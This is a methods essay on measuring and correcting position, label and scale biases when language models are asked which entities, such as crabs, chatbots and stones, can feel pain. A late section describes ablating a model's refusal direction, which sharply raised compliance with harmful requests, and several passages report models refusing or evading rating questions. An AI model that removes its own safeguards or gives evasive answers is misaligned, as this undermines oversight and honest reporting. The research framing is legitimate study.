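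For forced choices, researchers can write a better empty question by offering the same entity twice. If both options are "a crab", a model can only favour one because of its position or letter. In *SCOPE*, Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025) use a related method, sending a meaningless prompt many times and counting how often the model picks each position. Counting doesn't require token probabilities, but it assumes that the model has the same bias on a meaningless question as on a real one, and a current model may well treat a choice between two identical options as a mistake or a trick.

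### Averaging over real questions

Zhou and colleagues propose batch calibration, which averages the model's log-probability for each answer over all the questions in a batch, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on each question. The method needs no empty inputs, extra model calls or correct answers. On 13 classification tasks with Google's PaLM 2 models, it had the best average accuracy of the calibration methods they compared.

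For attributions, the method has a serious flaw, because the average depends on which entities are in the list. An unbiased model might have log-odds for "yes" of 3 for any mammal, 1 for a crab and −3 for any object. If the list contains a dog, a crab and eight objects such as stones and toasters, the average is −2. This looks like a strong bias toward "no", and subtracting it raises the crab's log-odds from 1 to 3. If the list contains eight mammals, a crab and a stone, the average is 2.2 and the crab's log-odds fall to −1.2. The model's answer about crabs is the same in both cases, but the correction changes the probability of "yes" from 0.73 to 0.95 with the first list and to 0.23 with the second.

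*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that the inventors of batch calibration list its dependence on the batch as its main limitation. The paper uses the method only to locate a bias and does not recommend it as a fix for deployed systems.

RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova's method, controls the mix of items by using a separate calibration set in which every answer is correct equally often. It computes each answer's average log-probability on this set, then subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability on all other questions. If half of the calibration questions have "yes" as the right answer, an unbiased model's average log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" should be equal, so the method treats any difference as bias. About 100 questions were enough for a stable estimate.

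The 12 open-weight models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested leaned toward "no" on yes/no questions. The study also used 12,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another and 12,000 four-option exam questions. This table gives the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning, on five of the ten datasets.

| Questions | No correction | "N/A" inputs | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
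|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Reading (yes/no) | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties of things (yes/no) | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Everyday situations (yes/no) | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Social science exams (four options) | 69.7% | 55.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% |

The gains on yes/no questions are large, but the "N/A" inputs make results noticeably worse on the exam questions. Batch calibration does nearly as well as RBCorr here, but these datasets had a balance of "yes" and "no" answers, so the test could not show that the method depends on their proportion.

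The instruction-tuned version of the same model gained much less: 5.8 points on arithmetic, about 2 on reading and nothing on the properties of things. The questions about properties, which include the one about iguanas, are the most similar to a question about crabs and pain. Most studies of attributions use models trained for conversation, so such corrections may not help them much.

A researcher can't build a balanced calibration set about pain without knowing which entities feel it. Bhatt and Ivanova's results give reason to doubt that a bias correction estimated on factual questions would work on these contested ones. They counted a borrowed correction as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain from a correction estimated on the target itself. Corrections from another dataset succeeded in 22% of 912 attempts, and corrections from another model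 or prompt format in about 10%. On average, those from another model or prompt format left slightly more bias than no correction. These conditions were favourable, since only one thing changed at a time and the models came from the same family.

### Estimating the pull of a label by moving the options

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found a way to balance the calibration questions without knowing any answers. Their method is called PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It treats the probability of an option letter as a product:

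P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(content printed beside it)

The prior is the model's bias toward the letter, and "∝" means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. If each option's content appears beside each letter once, the beliefs contribute equally to every letter's average log-probability, so any difference between these averages comes from the prior. Zheng and colleagues estimate the prior this way on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest.

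With two options, moving the contents means reversing their order. In the usual flip pair from the position-bias example, the model chose "A" 95% of the time when A was the crab and 73% when A was the chatbot. The log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the estimated bias toward "A" is their average, 2. A researcher would average this estimate over all the reversed pairs. If the model then gives "A" a probability of 0.98 in a single question where A is the dog and B the crab, the log-odds are 3.9. Subtracting the bias of 2 leaves 1.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.87 for the dog. For a hundred entities, this method takes about 5,200 calls, compared with 9,900 for asking about all 4,950 pairs in both orders.

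The prior combines label bias and position bias, which Zheng and colleagues regard as an advantage because one subtraction removes both. The method makes two stronger assumptions: that the model's belief about the options' contents doesn't depend on their order, and that the bias doesn't depend on which content appears in which position. Applying one estimate to the remaining questions also assumes that the bias is similar for all of them. If a model defaults to "A" only when it finds two options equal, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest for GPT-4o, the estimate will be too large for pairs with a clear preference and too small for close ones.

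Zheng and colleagues report that PriDe's priors transfer well between subjects, but they tested transfer only between exam questions in the same format. Bhatt and Ivanova, whose results seem to contradict theirs, also moved corrections between models and prompt formats and set a strict standard for success. Zheng and colleagues also found that the bias changed with the prompt. LLaMA-30B chose "C" too rarely when the prompt contained no examples and too often when it contained five. Both sets of results support estimating the bias on the study's own questions and in its own format. Bhatt and Ivanova also compared the two methods on exam questions with four Llama 2 models, and each method removed more bias than the other in two of the models.

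The same idea works for yes/no questions. If a researcher asks both "Can it feel pain?" and "Is it unable to feel pain?" about each entity in a sample, "yes" should be the right answer to half of the questions, whatever the entities are. If an unbiased model's log-odds for "yes" are −3 on the first question about a toaster, they should be +3 on the second, for an average of 0. A bias of 1 toward "yes" changes the values to −2 and +4, and their average of 1 equals the bias. A sample made up mostly of stones and toasters therefore doesn't distort the estimate. Like the polarity flip, though, this method handles uncertain answers poorly, and the correction spreads the resulting error to every other entity.

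### A term for order in the fitted scale

When the study's aim is a scale, the researcher can estimate position bias in the same step as the scores. The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each entity a score s, needs only one more number:

logit P(i chosen over j) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b when i is printed first, and

logit P(i chosen over j) = sᵢ − sⱼ − b when i is printed second.

The logit is the log-odds, and b is the bias toward the first option, which is negative when the bias favours the second. The model assumes that b is the same for every pair. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) trace this model to Davidson and Beaver (1977) and apply it to language models that judge pairs of texts, with a separate b for each judge.

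Fitting the order bias b is better than averaging over both orders and then fitting a plain scale, because averaging shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones. Suppose the dog is 1 above the crab, the crab is 1 above the chatbot, and b is 2. The averaged answers put each step at 0.45 but the distance from the dog to the chatbot at 1.05, and no single set of scores can reproduce both. The model with b avoids this conflict because it fits the two orders separately.

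Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 models, showing every pair in both orders. They then took five order-sensitive judges and kept mostly one order per pair, with only 5% of comparisons reversed. A scale that pooled all the judges and ignored order became markedly worse at predicting people's choices, while the scales with an order term stayed stable, even when the researchers added eight artificial judges that responded only to position.

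In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of term to 15 judges, including closed models. The term was +1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, +0.95 for GPT-5.1 and −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat. Opus would therefore pick the first of two equally good texts about 80% of the time, and DeepSeek-chat about 8%. The Opus figure comes from a single set of 30 texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a term of only +0.05, although it leaned strongly toward the second summary in *BayesJudge*.

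### When the data can separate bias from score

A fit can estimate b only if the choice of pairs and orders lets it separate position bias from the entities' scores. Suppose a researcher compares a chatbot with a dog, a crab and a stone, and always prints the chatbot second. The first option wins with log-odds of 3 for the dog, 2 for the crab and 0.5 for the stone (invented figures). The model may have no position bias and score the chatbot 0.5 below the stone, or it may have a bias of 1 toward the first option and score the chatbot 0.5 above the stone. Both explanations predict the same log-odds, as does any other combination in which the bias and the chatbot's score rise by the same amount. Collecting more samples in the same order wouldn't distinguish between them.

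One more comparison may be enough to measure the pull toward the first option. The dog and the crab both faced the same chatbot from the same position, so the dog's log-odds are 1 above the crab's, whatever the pull is. If the researcher prints the dog before the crab and the dog wins with log-odds of 2, the extra 1 must be the pull. After correcting for it, the chatbot ranks above the stone.

Cai and colleagues prove the general rule that a chain of comparisons must connect all the entities, and at least one loop of comparisons must have orders that don't cancel. Each step round a loop from one entity to the next counts as +1 if the entity being left was printed first in that comparison and −1 if it was printed second. The orders cancel if the steps add up to zero. In the example, going from dog to crab to chatbot and back to dog gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so b can be estimated. A pair shown in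 both orders is the shortest possible loop, with a total of 2.

By this rule, even a list with every pair printed in alphabetical order would be enough, as long as it has three or more entities. But the estimate of b then depends entirely on the assumption that the pull is the same for every pair. If the model favors the first option more strongly when a chatbot is involved, the loop through dog, crab and chatbot gives the wrong answer. It is much safer to estimate the chatbot's score by printing it first in some of its comparisons and second in others.

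Biases toward a feature of the entity's description, such as the affectionate description of the dog in Gray and colleagues' survey, are harder to remove because the feature doesn't change when the order does. Xu and colleagues show that a researcher who suspects that warm descriptions attract votes can't correct for this by adding a bonus c to the score of every warmly described entity and letting the software estimate c. Lowering c by any amount and raising those entities' scores before the bonus by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged.

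They confirmed this on 48 sets of texts, where the feature was wordiness. For each possible value of c, they refitted everything else and measured how well the model fit the judges' choices. The fit was the same to four decimal places at every value, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest. Then they made the short and wordy versions of the same content share one score. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, then varied between values of c by 10.8 in the smallest sets and by 172.7 in the largest. A difference of about 2 is usually enough to rule a value out. For the dog and the crab, this would mean using both a warm and a plain description of each.

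Statistical software may still report an estimate of c when the data contain no information about it. Many fits include a prior that assumes large values are unlikely, and this prior then determines the estimate. The fit counts as bias whatever part of the scores varies with the feature. This helped Xu and colleagues when wordiness was unrelated to quality. The share of the five best texts that the fit identified rose by 0.20 to 0.32 for five inexpensive judges. On a set of news summaries where people preferred the longer ones, the share fell from 0.52 to 0.43. If a researcher's warm descriptions mostly belong to mammals, the same correction would remove part of the lead that the model gives mammals for other reasons.

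### Checking a correction without correct answers

Nearly all the evidence for these methods is that they improve accuracy or agreement with people, and neither measure can test a correction to attributions. Xu and colleagues suggest applying a correction only if it does at least as well as the uncorrected fit on a few trusted comparisons. With ten or more such comparisons, their rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, although they put the upper limit on the failure rate at 6%. For pain, the trusted comparisons would be control items such as a dog against a stone, and a correction can pass on those and still misplace a crab or a chatbot.

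Other parts of the methods can't be used to measure attributions. Jeong and colleagues use their estimate to move correct answers into the positions a model tends to avoid, which requires knowing the correct answers. Cai and colleagues also adjust the judges' scores toward human preferences. That makes sense for a judge meant to predict what people like, but adjusting attributions this way would replace the model's stance with the public's.

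One way to check the correction is to ask a sample of pairs in both orders, estimate the order bias from half of them, and use that estimate to correct each order separately in the other half. If the correction works, both orders should give the same log-odds for choosing the crab over the chatbot. If a gap remains and varies from pair to pair, a single number doesn't describe the bias, and those pairs need to be asked in both orders. Agreement would show only that the correction has removed the effect of order. It wouldn't show whether crabs feel pain, or detect biases that affect both orders equally.

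### Closed models and reasoning models

The methods differ in what they need from the model and from the researcher.

| Method | Token probabilities | Extra questions | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free calibration | Needed, or many samples | A few for each prompt format | No |
| Batch calibration | Needed, or many samples | None | No, but the list must be balanced |
| RBCorr | Needed; sampling is less precise | About 100 | Yes |
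| PriDe | Needed, or many samples | 5% with two options, 15% with four | No |
| Bradley-Terry with an order term | Not needed | None if the order already varies | No |

Zhao and colleagues could read GPT-3's probabilities through OpenAI's interface, but by 2023 Zheng and colleagues received only text from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Where a provider returns no probabilities, they can be estimated by repeated sampling, but the extra queries cancel most of the savings that made a correction attractive, and the estimated log-odds are still infinite when every sample gives the same answer. The Bradley-Terry model handles this case better because it combines the choices from all pairs and can use even those in which the same entity is always chosen. If a language model always chooses the same position, however, its choices still provide no information about the entities.

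Reasoning models are harder to correct because their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write "yes" or "A", so the probability of that token will often be close to 1. Dividing by a content-free probability of 0.7 and renormalizing changes 0.999 only to 0.998. If the order of the options influenced the reasoning, correcting the last token doesn't remove that influence. Correcting a model while it writes may also be difficult. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* tried this with diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right, and the correction repaired 4 of 96 conditions. For a closed reasoning model, the practical choice is to sample whole answers, vary the order of the options between samples, and fit the order term to the choices.

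## Neutral options, ratings and free text

Forced choices and yes/no questions require the model to pick a side, and correcting the results afterwards cannot show whether it would have picked one without being forced to. To find out, a researcher can add a neutral option, ask the model to rate a single entity, or let it answer in its own words.

### The same comparison with and without a midpoint

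GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives in different countries came from prompts that allowed only "A" or "B". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the missing neutral option was responsible. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and on a four-point scale with no midpoint, where every answer favoured one country at least slightly. They asked about every pair three times in each order, rescaled the answers to 0–1 and averaged them for each country.

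Some countries scored noticeably higher than others on the four-point scale, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o answered "No preference" in every comparison, and all 11 countries scored exactly 0.5. Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings depend largely on how the question is asked and shouldn't count as evidence of a deep-seated bias.

This is a serious problem for forced choices, because nobody would guess from the four-point results alone that the model calls all these lives equal when it is allowed to. But indifference alone doesn't explain why the forced answers favored particular countries. If GPT-4o had no basis for choosing, averaging over both orders would leave every country near 0.5, apart from sampling error. The model may have used a consistent tie-breaker, like a shopper who always takes the nearer of two identical tins. In a forced choice, that habit would look like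 a firm preference. A tie-breaker should stop mattering once one option offers more lives, though, and the ten-to-one exchange rates came from comparisons of different numbers of lives. If the fitted curves behind those rates are reliable, tie-breaking doesn't fully explain the answers.

The "No preference" answers are also open to doubt. A model trained not to rank people by nationality would give this answer whatever its other tendencies. GPT-4o gave it about 330 times, at a temperature that allows variation, which looks more like a general rule about nationality than 55 comparisons that each ended in a tie. Such a rule may itself be a stance, since many people believe that all lives count equally.

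Comparisons of pain need two neutral options, "neither can feel pain" and "both can, about equally". With only one, a model that attributes no pain to either a chatbot or a stone would give the same answer as a model that attributes the same moderate pain to a crab and a lobster. Separate options distinguish these cases and provide the zero point that a fitted scale lacks.

### "Equal" and "it depends"

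In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested neutral options on 24 models while studying whether the models' stated values match their choices. To measure stated preferences, they had each model compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas between two actions that favour different values. Each task had a forced version, in which the model had to choose a side, and an expanded version, in which it could also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

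In the stated comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, the Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly chose a side, while variants of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model almost always gave neutral answers.

For each model, Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values by stated preferences and again by revealed preferences, leaving out all neutral answers. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, they also checked whether the two rankings matched more closely in more capable models.

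| Neutral answers allowed in | Match between stated and revealed rankings | Correlation of the match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither task | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Stated preferences only | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Both tasks | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Only the 0.58 is statistically significant. The improvement in the second row supports offering a neutral option. When a model could answer "equal" or "depends" about two values, the comparisons in which it still chose one predicted its later choices better than the forced comparisons did. The forced version apparently mixed weak preferences with strong ones.

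The same row also supports forced choices, because the models still had to pick an action in the dilemmas, and their choices agreed with values they had stated in another format. That agreement would be unlikely if forcing had simply created the preferences. Most of it disappeared once the models could abstain in the dilemmas too.

Part of the drop in the third row occurs simply because neutral answers leave too few comparisons to rank the values. The 16 values form 120 pairs, and connecting them all in one ranking takes at least 15 decisive comparisons. If 90% of the answers were neutral, only 12 decisive ones would remain, and some values would have no link to the others. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models with more than 99% neutral answers from this comparison, but rankings become unreliable well below that level. They also treated "Equal Preference" and "Depends" alike, although only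 the first means that two values matter equally. A model that answers "Depends" may have strong preferences that differ between situations.

### Telling evasion from indifference

A model that chooses the neutral option may be indifferent, or it may have a preference that it doesn't report. Distinguishing the two requires other questions.

A researcher can start by making the model choose between the members of each pair it called equal, in both orders and with several wordings. Suppose a model answers that a crab and a chatbot can feel equal pain. If it picks the crab in 52 of 100 forced choices, it is well described as indifferent. If it picks the crab in 95, it distinguishes between them in some way, though the distinction could still be only a tie-breaker.

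Making one option better, as in the choice between the car and the money, helps to rule that out. If a model still answers "No preference" when the choice is between saving one life in one country and a hundred in another, it isn't weighing the options. If it instead chooses one life in its favoured country over two in the other, its earlier neutral answer concealed a preference of some strength.

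The pattern of neutral answers across pairs also helps distinguish indifference from evasion, since indifference should be most common when the options are close and evasion when the subject is sensitive. If a model answers "equal" for a crab and a lobster but chooses a dog over a stone, its neutral answer is consistent with indifference. If it answers "it depends" whenever one option is a chatbot, even when the other is a dog, it has probably learned a rule about discussing AI systems.

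Two further comparisons would take more work but give stronger evidence. The first would give the model an indirect task, such as writing handling rules for live crabs, and check whether its forced choices predict the result better than its neutral answers do. The second would put the same questions to a model before and after post-training. If post-training made neutral answers common but left the ranking from the forced choices unchanged, it would have taught the model to withhold an existing preference. Khan and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues both show that the question format affects the answers, but neither study was designed to separate evasion from indifference.

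### Rating one entity at a time

A rating scale avoids the choice between two entities. A researcher can ask "How much pain can a crab feel, from 0 (none at all) to 100 (a great deal)?" without mentioning a chatbot. The answer can be moderate, which "yes" and "no" don't allow, and zero has a stated meaning, as in the survey by Ladak and colleagues. But rating scales also have biases, some of them similar to those in the earlier formats.

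At the ends of the scale, errors can go in only one direction. If a model rates a stone's capacity to feel at 0 nine times and at 10 once, the average is 1, although the model usually answers that the stone feels nothing. Small positive averages are therefore weak evidence of an attribution, and the median or the share of ratings above zero is more useful. Respondents may also avoid or favour the ends of the scale, which compresses or stretches the differences between entities.

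The midpoint of a rating scale has the same problem as a neutral answer. A pain rating of 50 for the chatbot could mean a moderate capacity for pain, an even chance that it feels any, or no opinion. Asking separately how likely it is that the chatbot feels pain and how intense the pain could be distinguishes the first two meanings, but identifying the third still requires a "don't know" option.

The layout of the scale also affects answers. Khan and colleagues gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of that generation. They reversed the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than the standard deviation between countries in people's answers (0.114), so a change of layout could look like a difference between countries.

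They also compared separate and comparative ratings, using pairs of job-application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The results clustered near neutral when the models rated each letter separately and were more spread out when the models rated their preference between the two. The difference was significant for three of the six cultural dimensions. Changing the scale from four to five or six points had a significant effect on five of them. By analogy, a model may rate a crab as moderately sentient by itself but as much more sentient when comparing it with a stone.

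Huang's study of moral dilemmas is more encouraging about current models. He compared differently worded ratings of the same course of action that should have produced the same stance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the spread between them was 0.10 to 0.21, while biases in the yes/no answers reached about 0.9. Nearly half of the variation between rating forms came from the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should", about a fifth from the direction of the scale, and only 2–3% from using 0–100 instead of 0–10. Repeating an identical question usually accounted for only about a tenth of the total spread, so a researcher with a limited number of calls should use them to vary the wording and direction rather than to repeat questions. For pain, the wordings need care, because "suffer" may not mean quite the same as "feel pain".

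### When the scores are printed as a list

Many prompts print the possible scores as a list with a description of each, which makes the rating a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues separated a preference for a score from a preference for a position on the list by reordering the list. They used ten orders for five scores. Five start from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and move the first score to the end each time, and the other five do the same with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Each score appears twice in every position, so a model with no preference for position would choose each position 20% of the time, however often it awards a particular score.

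When grading summaries of news articles, Gemma 3 27B chose the last score in the list 31.4% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 27.8% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose each position about equally often. The bias occurred on scales with two, three, five and nine scores, and for five of the six models it was weakest with three or five. These effects seem smaller than some of the position biases in forced choices, but they can still matter when the entities' ratings are close. For 15% to 41% of prompts, reordering the list of scores changed which of several texts got the best score.

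Order can affect scores even when a prompt lists no score options. When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, changing the order of the criteria changed the scores. A researcher who wants to ask about a crab's pain, fear and planning should therefore rotate their order across prompts or ask about each in a separate conversation.

### Asking for several estimates

If a single rating is unreliable, a researcher might ask the model for several in one answer and average them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on judgments of probability and quantity. The model gave five estimates with weights that had to sum to 1. One question was how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. One model answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates,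 it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

Asking for five estimates instead of one helped some models and harmed others. In one test, the prompt stated that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100%. Asking for five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b 10.7 percentage points further from 100% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 4.2 points closer. Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, not all of which compared the two formats. Only the gpt-oss-120b result was clearly larger than the minimum effect set beforehand.

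Resistance to irrelevant numbers was just as uneven. Before asking for a quantity, the prompt gave a number labelled as the output of a random generator. On a logarithmic scale, Qwen3-8B's direct estimates moved about 95% as far as this number did. Asking for five estimates reduced this to 34% in Qwen3-8B but raised it from 4% to 20% in gpt-oss-120b.

A later experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the calculation. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points on one task and 2.05 on another. For the same answers, whether the calculation used the weights changed the result by only about 0.05 points. The request had changed the estimates themselves, so ignoring the weights afterwards did not remove the added error.

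These tasks have correct answers, but there is no agreed answer to how much pain a crab feels, so the effects may differ in size for questions about pain. The problem at the ends of the scale probably remains. If a model has to give five different estimates of a stone's pain, they cannot all be zero, and their average will attribute a little pain to the stone. For pain, five separate conversations seem a better use of computation than five estimates in one.

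### Free text sorted by a second model

Free text removes the printed options. Huang had models state their decisions on moral dilemmas in this format. A second model, the judge, classified each answer as choosing the course with the better overall consequences, choosing the one that follows a moral rule, or making no clear commitment. Refusals had a separate category. The judge was to identify each decision, not evaluate it.

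Judges from two model families judged that 97.5% of 23,035 responses, collected across 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting, committed to a course. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a response committed at all, rather than which course it chose.

Huang also tested the judges for the biases that the free-text format was meant to avoid. Reversing the order of the judge's categories changed none of 2,257 committed classifications, and replacing the category names with neutral labels changed none of 1,123. He then classified 120 difficult cases without seeing the judges' results. He agreed with one judge in 87.9% of cases, and with the other in 78.3%, on whether there was a commitment. When he and a judge both found one, they almost always agreed on its direction.

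At least one of the study's twelve prompts began "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action, so the 97.5% does not measure how often models commit without being told to. Such a prompt still forces a choice in one sense, although a model can ignore the instruction more easily than it can avoid choosing from a list of two letters.

The median correlation of 0.87 between the free-text stances and the graded ratings also shows only that a model which rated a course more favourably in one dilemma than in another tended to choose it more often in the first in its free-text answers. The two formats could agree on this order and still differ on where the model switches from one course to the other. For attributions, they might rank dog, crab, chatbot and stone identically but disagree on whether the crab counts as feeling pain.

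Free text can still help explain a surprising rating. On one dilemma, Gemini 3 Flash rated a sacrificial course at +0.99, while the other models averaged about −0.7. When Huang reversed the scale, Gemini reversed its numbers, and in free text it also chose the sacrificial course. Its rating therefore reflected a real difference from the other models, not a misreading of the scale's direction.

To adapt the method to pain, the researcher has to tell the judge how to classify a sentence such as "Crabs respond to injury in ways that suggest they may feel pain." One judge might count this as affirming pain and another as uncertain. The judge's own view of crabs may also influence the classification. A simple way to test for this would be to replace the animal's name with "X" before the judge reads the answer, provided that the rest of the text doesn't identify the animal.

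### Recording refusals and missing answers

When no choice is recorded, the model may have answered that the two entities are equal, that it depends on what "pain" means, or that nobody knows. It may also have declined to discuss the subject, or the software may have failed to read a clear answer. The researcher should give each outcome its own category and keep the original text so that others can check the classification.

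When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort, Huang's strict decoder could not read 2,400 of 6,912 yes/no answers. All but one of the 2,400 contained a clear answer, written in emphasis marks with a full stop inside them. These failures were more common on dilemmas where the model had only a weak stance, so discarding them would have biased the sample toward firm stances. Software also flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but in 118 of them the model discussed the question and declined only to put a moral judgment on a numerical scale.

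Genuine refusals depend on the model's settings as well as the subject, and they can change over time. With reasoning switched off or set to low effort, Sonnet 4.6 refused almost all of 480 rating questions about two dilemmas involving a vet. With a fixed reasoning budget, it refused none of them. It had also not refused these dilemmas when tested at an earlier date. Reports of refusals, like reports of answers, therefore need to include the model version, settings and date.

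The denominator of each percentage must be clear, whatever answer categories are used. Suppose a model answers a question about chatbot pain 100 times, with 12 affirmations, 48 denials, 30 statements of uncertainty and 10 refusals (invented figures). It affirms pain in 12% of all answers but in 20% of the answers that either affirm or deny it. If the 40 uncertain answers and refusals were all counted as affirmations, the figure would be 52%. Reporting the counts lets readers see this range, which is much wider than the sampling error of either percentage.

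Jhang checked results by giving missing answers the worst possible values, and one difference between formats that was significant with 89 items was no longer significant when the missing 90th was included. This treatment makes sense for a technical failure, but less so for "it depends", which is an answer. Similarly, a fitted scale can reasonably count "equal" as half a win for each entity, but counting "it depends" the same way would treat an abstention as a tie.

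### Why a dilemma may draw a firmer answer than a crab

The high rate of commitment in Huang's study may not hold for questions about pain. In a dilemma, someone has to choose what to do, and even waiting is a choice. The story also supplies most of the relevant facts, and because the dilemmas are established ones, the models may have seen them in training, together with other people's decisions about them. Whether a crab feels pain is a factual question that experts dispute and the prompt doesn't answer, so "nobody knows" can be a complete and sensible reply. When the question is about the chatbot, developers may also have trained the model to express uncertainty.

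More than the subject of a question affects whether models take sides, because some of the models in *Mind the Gap* avoided doing so in nearly every dilemma. Those models could choose "Depends", whereas at least some of Huang's prompts told the model to decide. Many of Huang's models were also larger and newer. A researcher comparing dilemmas with questions about pain should use the same instruction and neutral options for both.

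One way to get a firmer answer about crabs is to turn the question into a decision, for example whether a cook should stun a crab before boiling it. But the answer then measures caution as well as attribution. If p is the probability that the crab feels pain, h the harm of boiling it conscious if it does, and c the cost of stunning it, a cook who weighs only these should stun the crab when

p × h > c.

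If the harm (h) is 20 and the cost of stunning is 1, stunning is worth recommending whenever the probability (p) that crabs feel pain is above 5%. A model could therefore recommend stunning every time while assigning a very low probability to crabs feeling pain. A researcher could estimate p × h by raising the cost until the recommendation changes, but would need a separate question about the severity of the harm to find p.

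## What models attribute to animals, machines and people

Psychologists use the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to measure how readily people see minds in other things. Respondents rate, for example, to what extent a television set experiences emotions or the average fish has free will, from 0 ("Not at All") to 10 ("Very Much"). In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and asked each question 100 times. The same team's later paper, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), repeated the measurements on the same models and extended them.

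The questionnaire has five questions each about technology, animals and natural objects such as the ocean. Each group covers intentions, emotions, consciousness, free will and having a mind of its own, so the group averages are comparable. Scores for individual entities are not comparable, because the cheetah appears only in the question about emotions and the fish only in the one about free will. The researchers added three questions about chatbots and five about the model itself, and the later paper also reports ratings of humans.

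Each question concerns one entity, so the order of entities can't affect the answer, and 100 repeats leave little sampling noise. The first paper found the same pattern whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. But every question asks how much of a capacity something has, and "Very Much" is always the high number, so a bias toward affirming or toward high numbers would raise every score.

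### Changing the model and asking again

Both papers are mainly about how the ratings change when the researchers alter the model. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kim and colleagues recorded these for 260 harmful and 260 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction r̂ that separates requests the model tends to refuse from requests it answers. They then removed that direction from every activation x while the model ran:

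x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ᵀx is how far x extends along the direction. After this change, the models complied with 77% to 100% of the harmful requests in a standard test, up from 2% to 8%.

In the later paper, Kim and colleagues made a second change by adding a multiple of a "consciousness" direction v̂ to the activations (x′ = x + c v̂). They found v̂ using example exchanges in which a model affirms or denies being conscious. The table shows the average ratings across the three models, along with those given by 500 US residents in 2023.

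| Entity | Unchanged model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness direction added | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | – |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Natural objects | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | – |

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes a model attribute less mind to animals and natural objects as well as to itself, which they regard as a side effect. They had another model rate how far each of the 260 harmful instructions treated the AI as having human-like qualities, and 97.7% got the lowest score.

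The later paper's title refers to restoring human beliefs, which fits the models' ratings of animals but not of chatbots, natural objects and technology. For those three groups, the unchanged models' ratings were within 0.2 of the human averages, and removing the refusal direction put them 1.8 to 2.0 above. Averaged over the four groups with human data, this change increased the distance from people's ratings from 0.6 to 1.6, and adding the consciousness direction raised it to 3.8. Both changes moved the models closer to the answers Americans give in the General Social Survey on religion, values and feelings, which is better evidence of more human-like answers.

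### Levels and differences

The average of 4.04 for animals is a level, and the rise from 4.04 to 5.59 is a difference between conditions. A difference can be informative even when the levels are biased, because a constant bias disappears on subtraction. If a rating y is the sum of a stance s and a response bias b, two conditions give

y₂ − y₁ = (s₂ − s₁) + (b₂ − b₁)

and the second bracket is zero only if the bias is the same in both.

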